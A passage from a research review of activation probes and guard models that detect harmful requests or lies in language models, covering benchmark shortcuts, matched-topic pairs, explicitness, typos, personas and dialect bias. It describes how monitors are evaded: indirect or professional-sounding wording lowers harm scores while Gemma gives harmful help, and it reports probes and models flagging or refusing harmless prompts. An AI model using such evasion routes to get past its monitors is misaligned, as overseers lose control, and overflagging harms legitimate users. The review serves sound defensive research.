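The experiment with "cleaned" prompts described earlier tested phrasing more directly. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt but kept its form. The probes still flagged most of the cleaned prompts, including 71% to 79% of those based on AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine.

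The final periods that Llorente-Saguer noticed in AdvBench prompts could have contributed to the poor results on cleaned prompts. A probe that uses only the last token could easily detect a final period, and a cleaned prompt would probably keep it. But HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts don't end with punctuation, and probes trained on those collections did just as badly on the cleaned versions.

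The probes classified most of the cleaned prompts as harmless once GPT-4o had reworded them, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on the phrasing of harmful prompts. All of the reworded prompts were harmless, which weakens this evidence. A probe that classifies anything unlike its harmful training examples as harmless would also get them right, and the tests on new collections suggest that these probes often do that. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would have shown whether the probes could still recognize them.

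Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models correctly classified about 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of the harmless instructions. The researchers take this to mean that the models recognize harm but the probes fail to pick up that information. They may be right, but they tested the models only on the original collections, which probes also classify well after training on them. Testing the models on the cleaned prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

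### Recognizing the dataset instead of the request

Probes can also score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt comes from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and instructions hidden in material an AI agent processes, such as emails.

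Researchers usually put some of each dataset in the training set and the rest in the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares this with training on all but one of the datasets and testing on the one left out. The usual method overstated overall AUROC by 8.4 percentage points and accuracy on individual datasets by 1 to 25 points.

The makeup of the benchmark helps explain the gap. Of the 17 datasets left after the researchers merged two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A classifier can label prompts from those 11 correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from.

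*When Benchmarks Lie* looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features that are easier to interpret. It found that 28% of the features that mattered most to the classifier were shortcuts, meaning their link with harm depended on which datasets were in the training mix. Register could also become a shortcut if the malicious datasets were more casual than the harmless ones.

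Probes may also use individual words as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Intent*, a paper whose subtitle calls linear probes "sophisticated keyword counters", reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. The probes clearly depended on those words. But an AUROC below 0.10 is far below chance, which means that harmless prompts nearly always scored higher than harmful ones. The editing itself may have lowered the harmful prompts' scores, perhaps by producing text unlike anything in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the probes used only keywords.

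Probes that monitor a conversation as it unfolds also rely on keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that such probes often flagged harmless prompts for containing sensitive biological terms. The proposed fix is to train the probe to require evidence from several parts of the text instead of a single alarming term.

The same paper also has evidence that probes respond to more than the words in the text. The researchers fine-tuned models to use ciphers that replace individual characters, then applied probes trained on the original models. The probes reached AUROCs as high as 0.9885. Enciphered text doesn't contain the usual keywords, so the probes must have responded to something the model computed from it. But that could have been the topic rather than what the user was asking for.

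### Same topic, different request

Schwarz ran the most direct test, using language models to draft pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing. One request in each pair is for a harmful action and the other is for legitimate work, as in the earlier example of adapting a malicious program for an attack or analyzing it after a break-in. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and accepted 450, divided into four sets. The main set has 70 pairs in ten categories.

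Schwarz built a mean-difference probe for each of five models using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The threshold was the score that 95% of a separate group of AdvBench prompts exceeded. Schwarz first tested the probes on more AdvBench prompts and on XSTest, a collection of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The same probes and thresholds were then used on the matched pairs:

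| Model | AUROC, AdvBench and XSTest | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

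The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, they flagged at most 1.2% at the same thresholds.

Within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher. That doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because the score may also depend on the topic. Suppose a request to spread malware scores 9 and a request to analyze it scores 8, while a request to break into a house scores 7 and a request to secure one scores 6. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to flag the break-in request also flags the request to analyze malware.

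Schwarz's results are consistent with this explanation. With the Llama probe, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% of pairs. When Schwarz shuffled the harmless requests within each category, so that most pairs no longer shared a specific topic, the figure fell to 71%. The drop was slightly larger for Mistral 7B and smaller for the other three models, and for Qwen 2.5 32B it was not quite statistically significant.

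New thresholds helped only partly. Schwarz chose them using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the three other sets of pairs, the original thresholds flagged 47% to 100% of the harmless requests.

Other classifiers made the opposite mistake and missed many harmful requests. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network on the same examples and set their thresholds the same way. Across the five models, these probes flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the main set, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B had the best balance, catching 67% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging 7% of harmless ones.

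A developer who tested only on AdvBench and XSTest would have had little warning of this, because all these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 there.

On the matched pairs, the text-only baselines scored close to chance, well below the activation probes' AUROC of 0.70 to 0.86. Trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, a classifier based on words scored 0.535 and one based on short character sequences scored 0.567. The activation probes were therefore using more than word counts, but they still weren't accurate enough to be usable on these requests.

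Schwarz was the only human reviewer of the pairs and withheld the text of the requests because some of it is sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check how well the pairs match. As a partial check, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each request without seeing Schwarz's labels, and its labels matched 94% of them. Dropping the pairs with disputed labels changed the results only slightly. But when the model compared the two requests in each pair, it rated their form as the same only 72% of the time, so differences in phrasing could still have helped or hindered the probes.

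### The case for a general harm direction

Llorente-Saguer used nearly the same training method and reached a more favorable conclusion. The study covered 12 small models, three from each of four families: a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction for each model using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts.

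The best method for fitting probes had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The mean-difference probe had a similar AUROC, 0.975, but caught fewer harmful prompts, 70.6%. On harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which were not used in training, the best method's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. Results were similar for larger models in one family, up to 9 billion parameters.

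Removing a model's tendency to refuse barely changed the best method's average AUROC. This suggests the probe was not simply detecting whether the model was about to refuse.

Llorente-Saguer's findings don't contradict Schwarz's, because Llorente-Saguer didn't test harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Schwarz adapted the mean-difference method from Llorente-Saguer's work and also found near-perfect separation between AdvBench and XSTest. Schwarz's probes failed only on matched pairs.

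Llorente-Saguer's results conflict more directly with those of Wang and colleagues, since both studies tested probes on harmful prompts from datasets not used in training. But Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench and tested on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, all of which consist mostly of commands. Wang and colleagues trained on datasets of mostly questions and tested on commands, which is a much bigger change in form. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall even when the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

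It is also unclear how much of Llorente-Saguer's result a text-only baseline could match. The study ruled out the possibility that harmful prompts are just less predictable to the model, since a score based on predictability had an AUROC of at most 0.67. But it did not test a word-count classifier. Schwarz's text-only baselines, trained on the same two collections, did nearly as well as activation probes at separating AdvBench from XSTest, a comparison on which Llorente-Saguer's best method had an average AUROC of 0.998.

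Some guard models did better than the probes on the same test. At a 1% false-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 99.6%. Latent Guard caught 57.6%, and the guard model ShieldGemma caught 30.4%. These figures are uncertain because the seven or eight highest-scoring of the test's 750 harmless prompts determined the threshold. For one model, the best probe's 95% confidence interval ran from 46% to 84%.

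Even when a probe finds a stable direction, other directions may also separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a probe that takes the highest value of each activation across all tokens with one that uses only the last token. Both worked well, but their directions were about 73 degrees apart. Removing the last-token direction from the activations hardly affected the probes that used all tokens.

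Two probes on the same model could therefore react differently to the same dialect. If researchers found that African American English overlapped with one probe's harm direction, they would still need to test the other probe.

The study also gives reason for caution about a plot in which Wang and colleagues found that cleaned and harmful prompts clustered together. The plot shows only the directions in which activations vary most. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction was nearly at right angles (about 82 degrees) to the direction in which harmless prompts varied most. Two groups could therefore overlap in such a plot and still be easy for a probe to separate.

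### Why do the XSTest results differ so much?

Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Schwarz's mean-difference probes flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Not specified for this test | 100 from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca |
| Layer | Last | Chosen separately for each model |
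| Tokens | Last token only | Highest value of each activation across tokens |
| Threshold | The classifier's own boundary | The score that 95% of harmful prompts exceeded |
| XSTest prompts flagged | 40–80% | 0–1.2% |

Wang and colleagues found similar failures on new data at the first, middle and last layers, so the choice of layer is probably not the main cause. Schwarz's support vector machines flagged none of the XSTest prompts, so the type of classifier probably isn't the main cause either.

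The threshold is a more likely cause. A support vector machine normally puts its boundary in the middle of the gap between the two classes, whereas Schwarz's rule puts the threshold near the bottom of the harmful scores. If the classes are far apart, the middle of the gap is much lower than Schwarz's threshold, so the support vector machine will flag more of the unfamiliar prompts that score between the two classes. XSTest prompts may well score there, because they combine alarming words with harmless requests.

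The training prompts could matter just as much. XSTest consists largely of short questions. If a probe was trained on harmful questions and harmless commands, both the question form and the word "kill" could lead it to flag "How to kill a Python process", whereas only the word could if it was trained on AdvBench commands. We don't know which prompts Wang and colleagues used, so we can't tell how much the choice of prompts contributed.

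The rate can vary widely between detectors, even on the same models. Another detector in Schwarz's study flagged 63% to 70% of the XSTest prompts. It reads activations while the model writes its reply, compares them with stored harmful and harmless examples, and flags the request if the activations are closer to the harmful ones.

A low flag rate on XSTest is also limited evidence that a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. The word-based baseline flagged only 4.8% of these prompts and the character-based one 0.8%, although neither did much better than chance on the matched pairs. In Llorente-Saguer's study, HarmBench was easier to separate from XSTest (average AUROC 0.979) than from ordinary Alpaca instructions (0.961). XSTest uses words from dangerous topics in questions that can be about something else, such as ending a computer process, while Schwarz's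 harmless requests stay on the dangerous topic.

Length may explain part of the gap between XSTest and the matched pairs. Requests in Schwarz's main set are 20 to 38 words long, much longer than a typical XSTest question. The mean-difference probe uses each activation's highest value across tokens, which tends to be higher in longer prompts. If AdvBench prompts were longer on average than Alpaca prompts, the probe could have learned to give long prompts higher scores. But this effect can't explain the whole gap, because the text-only baselines don't use maximum activations and still flagged 66% and 80% of the harmless requests in the pairs.

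### Is the problem the activations or the training examples?

Training data can help a probe tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic only if the model's activations differ between them. To check whether they do, Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, using three of the models, and tested them on pairs left out of training. The probes' AUROCs were 0.980 to 0.995. With thresholds chosen on the training pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 4% to 11%.

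Without retraining, the probes also distinguished harmful from harmless requests in pairs from two of the other sets, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982, so what they learned applied beyond the 70 pairs in the main set.

A broader training set helped even without matched pairs. Schwarz trained two other kinds of probe on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Both corrected for the way activations normally vary, much as Fisher's linear discriminant does. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they caught 56% to 91% of the harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of the harmless ones.

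These figures may be optimistic, because Schwarz picked the two methods after seeing how well they ranked the matched pairs. The new probes also used the model's chat format, different training data and a different way of combining tokens, so we can't attribute the improvement to the data alone. Still, probes don't have to have the original probes' very high false-positive rates on harmless requests about dangerous topics. Google's selected probe, for example, had a much lower rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks.

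The original probes therefore seem to have failed mainly because of how researchers trained them. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic, wording and the request itself, so a probe can separate them without learning which of these differences makes a request harmful.

But success on matched pairs doesn't prove that a probe has learned to recognize the request either. Schwarz trained text-only classifiers on the pairs, and they also did well, with AUROCs of 0.955 using words, 0.954 using characters, and 0.908 using sentence embeddings. Adding activation predictions to a text-only classifier produced no measurable improvement for any of the three models.

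Some words must still distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Schwarz defines the harmless requests as asking for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation, research or prevention, so matching requests by topic can introduce a difference in register. A classifier could learn to treat the vocabulary of such work as a sign that a request is harmless. Someone with bad intentions could then lower the score by borrowing that vocabulary, while a person who asked for legitimate help in casual language might get a higher score.

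The good results on the other sets of pairs are only weak evidence against this. Schwarz used the same definition of a harmless request for all of them, so the same vocabulary could help a probe separate the requests in each set. The study also reports this kind of transfer only for activation probes. A stricter test would reverse the usual vocabulary, with harmful requests phrased like professional research and harmless ones in everyday language. A probe that had learned to recognize what was being requested would still give the harmful requests higher scores, while one that relied on professional wording would tend to give the harmless ones higher scores.

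## Do scores change when only the wording changes?

Activation probes and guard models often score the same request differently when only its wording changes. The evidence is strongest for explicitness, where plainer wording raised flag rates by tens of percentage points. The published tests of activation probes are too coarse to show whether slang or dialect affects scores.

### Indirect, direct and blunt requests

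Karne prepared versions of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness. An indirect version implies its aim, a direct version states it plainly, and a blunt version states it outright with no softening. Each original request already matched one level, so Karne kept it unchanged and used Claude Opus 5 to write the other two.

Two people checked 100 of these sets. They judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% by chance, mostly because they ranked the direct version above the blunt one. Comparisons with the indirect versions are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the direct and blunt versions.

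The table gives the share of the 647 requests that each detector flagged. Every threshold was the one that flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts:

| Detector | Input | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | Text | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 43% | 79% | 94% |
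| Attention probe | Activations | 45% | 94% | 99% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 44% | 72% | 87% |

Every detector flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, and reading activations did not prevent this. The linear probe's flag rate rose by 51 percentage points, between the increases for WildGuard (45) and Qwen3Guard (59). gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, was the least sensitive to wording. But it also missed about a quarter of the blunt requests, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs.

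Length doesn't explain the pattern, though it may have made the effect larger for some probes. The indirect versions were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens in the request went from 21% to 96%, the steepest rise of any activation-based detector in the study, possibly because the extra words in the indirect versions diluted the signal.

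The protected model, Gemma 4 31B, also represented the indirect versions as less harmful. Karne measured how far each request's activations lay along the harm direction that Latent Guard uses, in standard deviations of ordinary harmless prompts. Averaged over all 647 requests, Karne's figures are about 2.1 for the indirect versions, 3.6 for the direct ones and 4.8 for the blunt ones. The threshold was also about 2.1.

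Gemma's behavior changed in the same direction. In eight attempts per request, it gave harmful help at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, the harm reading fell by 3.8 standard deviations. Karne selected these requests because Gemma's behavior changed, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

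The probes tended to miss the requests that the model answered. The linear probe flagged 67% of the indirect versions that Gemma refused, but only 21% of those that Gemma answered.

### Changing a guard's verdict without changing the text

A blunt version of a request differs from an indirect one in its words as well as its tone, and some of those words may be evidence of harm. Karne tried to isolate explicitness by steering Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text.

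Karne first calculated the average shift in activations from the indirect to the blunt versions, using half of the requests. The next step was to add this shift to the activations for indirect requests from the other half. Karne repeated the test with a shift calculated from 450 harmless prompts, also rewritten at three levels. The test used only requests that Gemma had answered, and Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these before any steering. A strength of 1 is the average distance between an indirect version and its blunt counterpart:

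| Shift added to the activations | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From harmful requests | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| From harmful requests, with the harm direction removed | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| From harmless prompts | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't just responding to any disturbance of its activations. The shift from harmless prompts worked nearly as well as the one from harmful requests. At full strength, it also raised the guard's internal harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.3 from the harmful-request shift.

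This is a direct example of the overlap between style and harmful content described earlier. But Qwen3Guard is a guard model trained to label harm, so the overlap may come from that training. The shift may also contain more than explicitness, because Karne's rewriting instructions, which were the same for the harmless prompts, asked for charged vocabulary at the bluntest level. Karne describes the result as consistent with the explanation but does not claim that it is proof.

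Karne didn't steer any activation probes. Steering wouldn't be necessary for a linear probe, because researchers could directly calculate how the shift measured on harmless prompts affects the score, as w · d. They could do the same with a shift from Standard American English to AAE.

### Is bluntness real evidence of harm?

Karne's rewriting instructions allowed mentions of malicious intent, illegality or a victim in the blunt version but not in the direct version. A detector that scores the blunt version higher may therefore be responding to this extra content rather than to style. This partly supports an argument a developer might make, that detectors should respond to blunt wording because a plainly stated aim leaves less room for an innocent reading.

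The reply is weaker for the step from indirect to direct, which accounts for most of the linear probe's increase (from 43% to 79%). The direct versions contained no stated malice, and the indirect ones could still produce harmful answers. Karne had two automated graders assess Gemma's answers to the 344 requests it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version. For 86% of these requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. A detector that does not flag the indirect version is therefore missing a request that can lead to much the same harm.

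Plainer wording also seems to cause more false alarms. Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 harmless prompts in their original wording and 0.6% of the same prompts in indirect wording. The difference is only about 16 prompts. Karne does not report this comparison for the activation probes, or any results for harmless prompts in blunt wording.

Even if blunt wording is evidence of harm, it may not be strong enough to justify a flag. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and blunt wording appears in 30% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The probability that a blunt request is harmful is then

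0.001 × 0.30 / (0.001 × 0.30 + 0.999 × 0.03) ≈ 1%

Bluntness makes harm ten times as likely in this invented example, but 99% of blunt requests are still harmless. Bluntness would be even weaker evidence of harm among people who ask about dangerous subjects bluntly out of professional habit, such as emergency doctors or security analysts.

### Other kinds of rewording

Mishra and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They combined different detection methods, training sets and token positions into 38 activation readers, and tested them on 2,248 reworded prompts:

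| Change | Request | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording: question form, slang, technical terms, dialect or misspelling | Harmful | 662 |
| Persuasive framing | Harmful | 750 |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Harmful | 300 |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Harmless | 300 |
| One or two alarming words | Harmless | 236 |

The experiment compared a detector's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful requests above ordinary harmless ones, on the original harmful requests and on reworded versions. Surface rewording lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 when it was trained on 100 examples per class, but by only 0.02 with 2,000. Even with more training data, persuasive framing lowered AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model.

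The small drop for surface rewording is weak evidence about the effect of dialect, because the 662 prompts combine dialect and slang with three other kinds of change, and neither the paper nor its appendices separate them. If slang raised scores and technical terms lowered them, the two effects could partly cancel out. All 662 prompts are also harmful, so they can't produce a false alarm.

AUROC would also hide over-flagging here. If dialect raised every score, harmful requests in dialect would score further above harmless requests in standard English, and the detector would look more robust.

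### What do activations add to the text?

The table compares the activation readers with Mishra and colleagues' text-only baselines on all the reworded prompts. Both were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class. The activation readers used the last token of the user's instruction. For the last column, the researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The models refused 32% of the harmful prompts.

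| Detector | Input | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.81 | 36% |
| Words and two-word phrases | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 35% |

Latent Guard ranked the prompts less well than a classifier that used only words and two-word phrases. The other activation-based detectors did about as well as the classifiers that used sentence embeddings. Most of what these detectors learned was therefore also available from the text, so they could easily learn the same stylistic associations as a text classifier.

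Activations clearly outperformed sentence embeddings in one case, harmful requests with persuasive framing, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on the embeddings. This advantage appeared in all 15 models but required 2,000 training examples per class.

### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

The harmless prompts provide the most direct evidence that wording can cause false alarms in activation probes. Mishra and colleagues made 236 of them by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 replace one or two words in an ordinary instruction with violent or criminal-sounding ones. Claude Opus 5.5 then checked that each request was unchanged and still harmless. One of these prompts was "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination."

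At thresholds that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the detectors flagged about a third of the reworded harmless ones. The original version of Latent Guard flagged 30%, a linear probe with 2,000 training examples per class flagged 35%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%. The models themselves refused only 4.5%.

These rates combine prompts with alarming words and prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Both changes are more extreme than a shift from formal to casual English. The researchers themselves read only ten of the alarming rewrites and considered about two of them weak.

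Training on harmless requests that sound harmful shifted the linear probe's false alarms to another style of prompt. The larger training sets included many such requests, and the probe learned to tell them from harmful ones. But when Mishra and colleagues set the probe's threshold using only the prompts with alarming words, it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping. A developer who tests only one style could therefore miss a serious problem with another.

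### Why the token position matters

A probe can respond to wording because the model's representation of the request has changed, or because the model has become more likely to refuse. While developing Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the user's instruction is the better place to detect a change in how the model represents the request, and the last template token is the better place to detect a change in how likely it is to refuse. The model computes the first word of its reply from its activations at the last template token, so any tendency to refuse has to be present there.

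Mishra and colleagues measured this with Π, the statistic described earlier, which is zero when a score contains nothing specific to one model's refusals. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with 0.45 for the models' own probability of refusing. The gap was larger on the reworded prompts, at 0.05 and 0.42. The link with refusal also depended on the layer, and at the last template token it became noticeable only about 40% to 50% of the way through the model.

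For example, one harmless prompt asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama 3 8B answered, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the instruction. Gemma 3 12B refused, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the last template token.

Reading the later token improved detection. With the same matched thresholds, Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts there, compared with 23% at the end of the instruction. But all the readers that clearly caught more than the models refused were also closely linked to the models' refusals. Some of the improvement also arose because the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases. In a check of 135 replies that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

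Karne's main linear probe and Latent Guard both used activations at the last token of the instruction, so their response to explicitness probably doesn't just reflect the model's decision to refuse. A dialect test on a probe at the last template token would be harder to interpret, because a difference in scores between dialects might reflect only how often the model refuses requests in African American English. Testing both positions would help show whether it does.

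### Typing errors

Typos are almost unrelated to what a writer wants, so they test a probe's response to wording without the complication that bluntness raises. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how ordinary typing errors affect probes on Llama 3.1 8B. All three work at Zenity, a security company. Zenity builds activation probes of this kind (Zenity Labs, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*), so it has a commercial interest in the results.

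Changing about three characters in each test prompt lowered a linear probe's true-positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a 1% false-positive rate. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The changes, mostly near the end of the prompt, were neighboring-key typos, misplaced capitals or altered final punctuation. The probe was trained on the final token of the user's message, using prompts from 29 datasets.

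Which tokens the probe used mattered more than the type of classifier. A small neural network that used the same final token lost 12.5 points, but probes that used every token in the message lost at most 0.5, because a typo's effect is large but local. A typo rotated the activation vector at the misspelled word by 43 to 56 degrees on average, and within about ten tokens the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. When David and colleagues added 30 neutral tokens after the message and trained the probe on the last of them, typos lowered its score by only 0.6 points.

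This rotation was measured at the misspelled word. Zenity Labs notes that it is larger than the 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts, but that angle was measured at the end of the message, so the comparison is misleading. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final vector by only 4.7 degrees.

When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the probe on the final token lost 6.9 points and an attention probe lost 3.8, but a small neural network that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8. Dialect features also tend to occur throughout a message, so this test may be the closer comparison for AAE. However, unlike random typos, dialect follows regular patterns that a model has seen many times in training.

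Typos barely changed most scores. With the final-token probe, however, they raised the scores of 5% of harmless prompts by at least 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the scores of 5% of malicious prompts by at least 0.49, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

People who make many typos could also face more false alarms, but the study doesn't show how many more, because David and colleagues chose a new threshold for the prompts with typos that kept the false-positive rate at 1%. A deployed detector would normally keep its old threshold.

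These losses are also measured from an unusually high baseline, because the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. On datasets left out of training, the final-token probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious prompts without typos. Adding typos lowered that average by 3.5 points.

### Sarcasm, recitals and personas

Deception probes check a model's replies for lies. Researchers train them in a similar way to detectors of harmful requests, and these probes can also respond to a manner of speaking instead of to lying.

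*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing deception probes on replies from Llama 3.3 70B that were false or misleading but not meant to deceive anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies in which the model was openly sarcastic, played a game of giving wrong answers, or recited a dishonest line as an actor. They flagged less than 36% of the replies in which it paraphrased or translated dishonest lines. The recited, paraphrased and translated lines came from the same collection, so their content alone can't explain the difference.

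The two probes disagreed most when the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs. The probe trained on role-play examples flagged 96% of these replies, while the one trained on instructions to complete facts truthfully or falsely flagged 4%. Both probes monitored the same model. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other probes or models.

Whether a probe is wrong to flag a persona depends on what the probe is for. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view from Gupta and colleagues. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, they count the statement as a lie, because the model says otherwise when it isn't playing a part. By their definition, a probe that doesn't flag the statement has failed.

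One study tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions both as themselves and as one of 15 characters. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play a character.

To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but has the wrong brackets, while "[11]" is false but has the right ones. Many probes depended on whether the reply followed instructions or on how probable it was. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

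## Are speakers of some dialects flagged more often?

No published study appears to report how often an activation probe on a chat model flags harmless requests in different dialects. In other kinds of filter, dialect can change the false-positive rate by more than 15 percentage points, but whether the rate rises or falls depends on the filter and the dialect.

Probe builders know about the risk. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) points out that a probe inherits biases from its training data and from the model it reads, so its error rates can differ across demographic groups. As the previous section explained, the closest test of activation-based detectors, by Mishra and colleagues, can't give a false-positive rate for any dialect.

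### Filters for image generators

The nearest substitute is Kim and colleagues' audit of filters that screen requests to image generators. They ran their Standard American English prompts and the 23,080 dialect versions through three filters. Two of these were NSFW-T, a small text classifier built on a compact relative of BERT, and OpenAI's proprietary moderation service, which scores text for several kinds of harm.

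LatentGuard (a different system from the Latent Guard detector for chat models) is the most like an activation probe. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a small trained component compares them with stored vectors for harmful concepts. LatentGuard flags the prompt if the similarity passes a threshold. Unlike a chat model, the encoder doesn't answer the prompt, and the prompts describe scenes instead of asking for help.

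The table gives the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged:

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmless | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
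| Colloquial Singapore English | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 0.2 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 0.2 | 25.4 |

LatentGuard flagged harmless prompts in African American English about twice as often as the same prompts in Standard American English. It flagged fewer in Indian English than in Standard American English, and the small drop for Chicano English was not statistically significant.

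It also flagged more of the harmful prompts in AAE, with the rate rising from 37.3% to 52.4%. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, although flags on harmful prompts are correct. AAE seems to raise scores in general rather than improve recognition of harm. The average score rose by 1.48 for harmless prompts and 1.11 for harmful ones, on a scale where the threshold is about 9. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a shift of about 0.38 standard deviations would explain both the increase for harmful prompts and the increase from 3.8% to 8.1% for harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for Standard American English would have had much the same effect.

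A higher average score doesn't always mean more false alarms. The average score for harmless prompts in Chicano English also rose, by 0.77, but LatentGuard did not flag more of them.

NSFW-T had the largest increases in false alarms. It flagged nearly 44% of harmless prompts in Chicano English, 28 points more than in Standard American English. Its rate for Jamaican English was roughly half the Standard American English rate, so being far from standard English is not enough to cause more false alarms.

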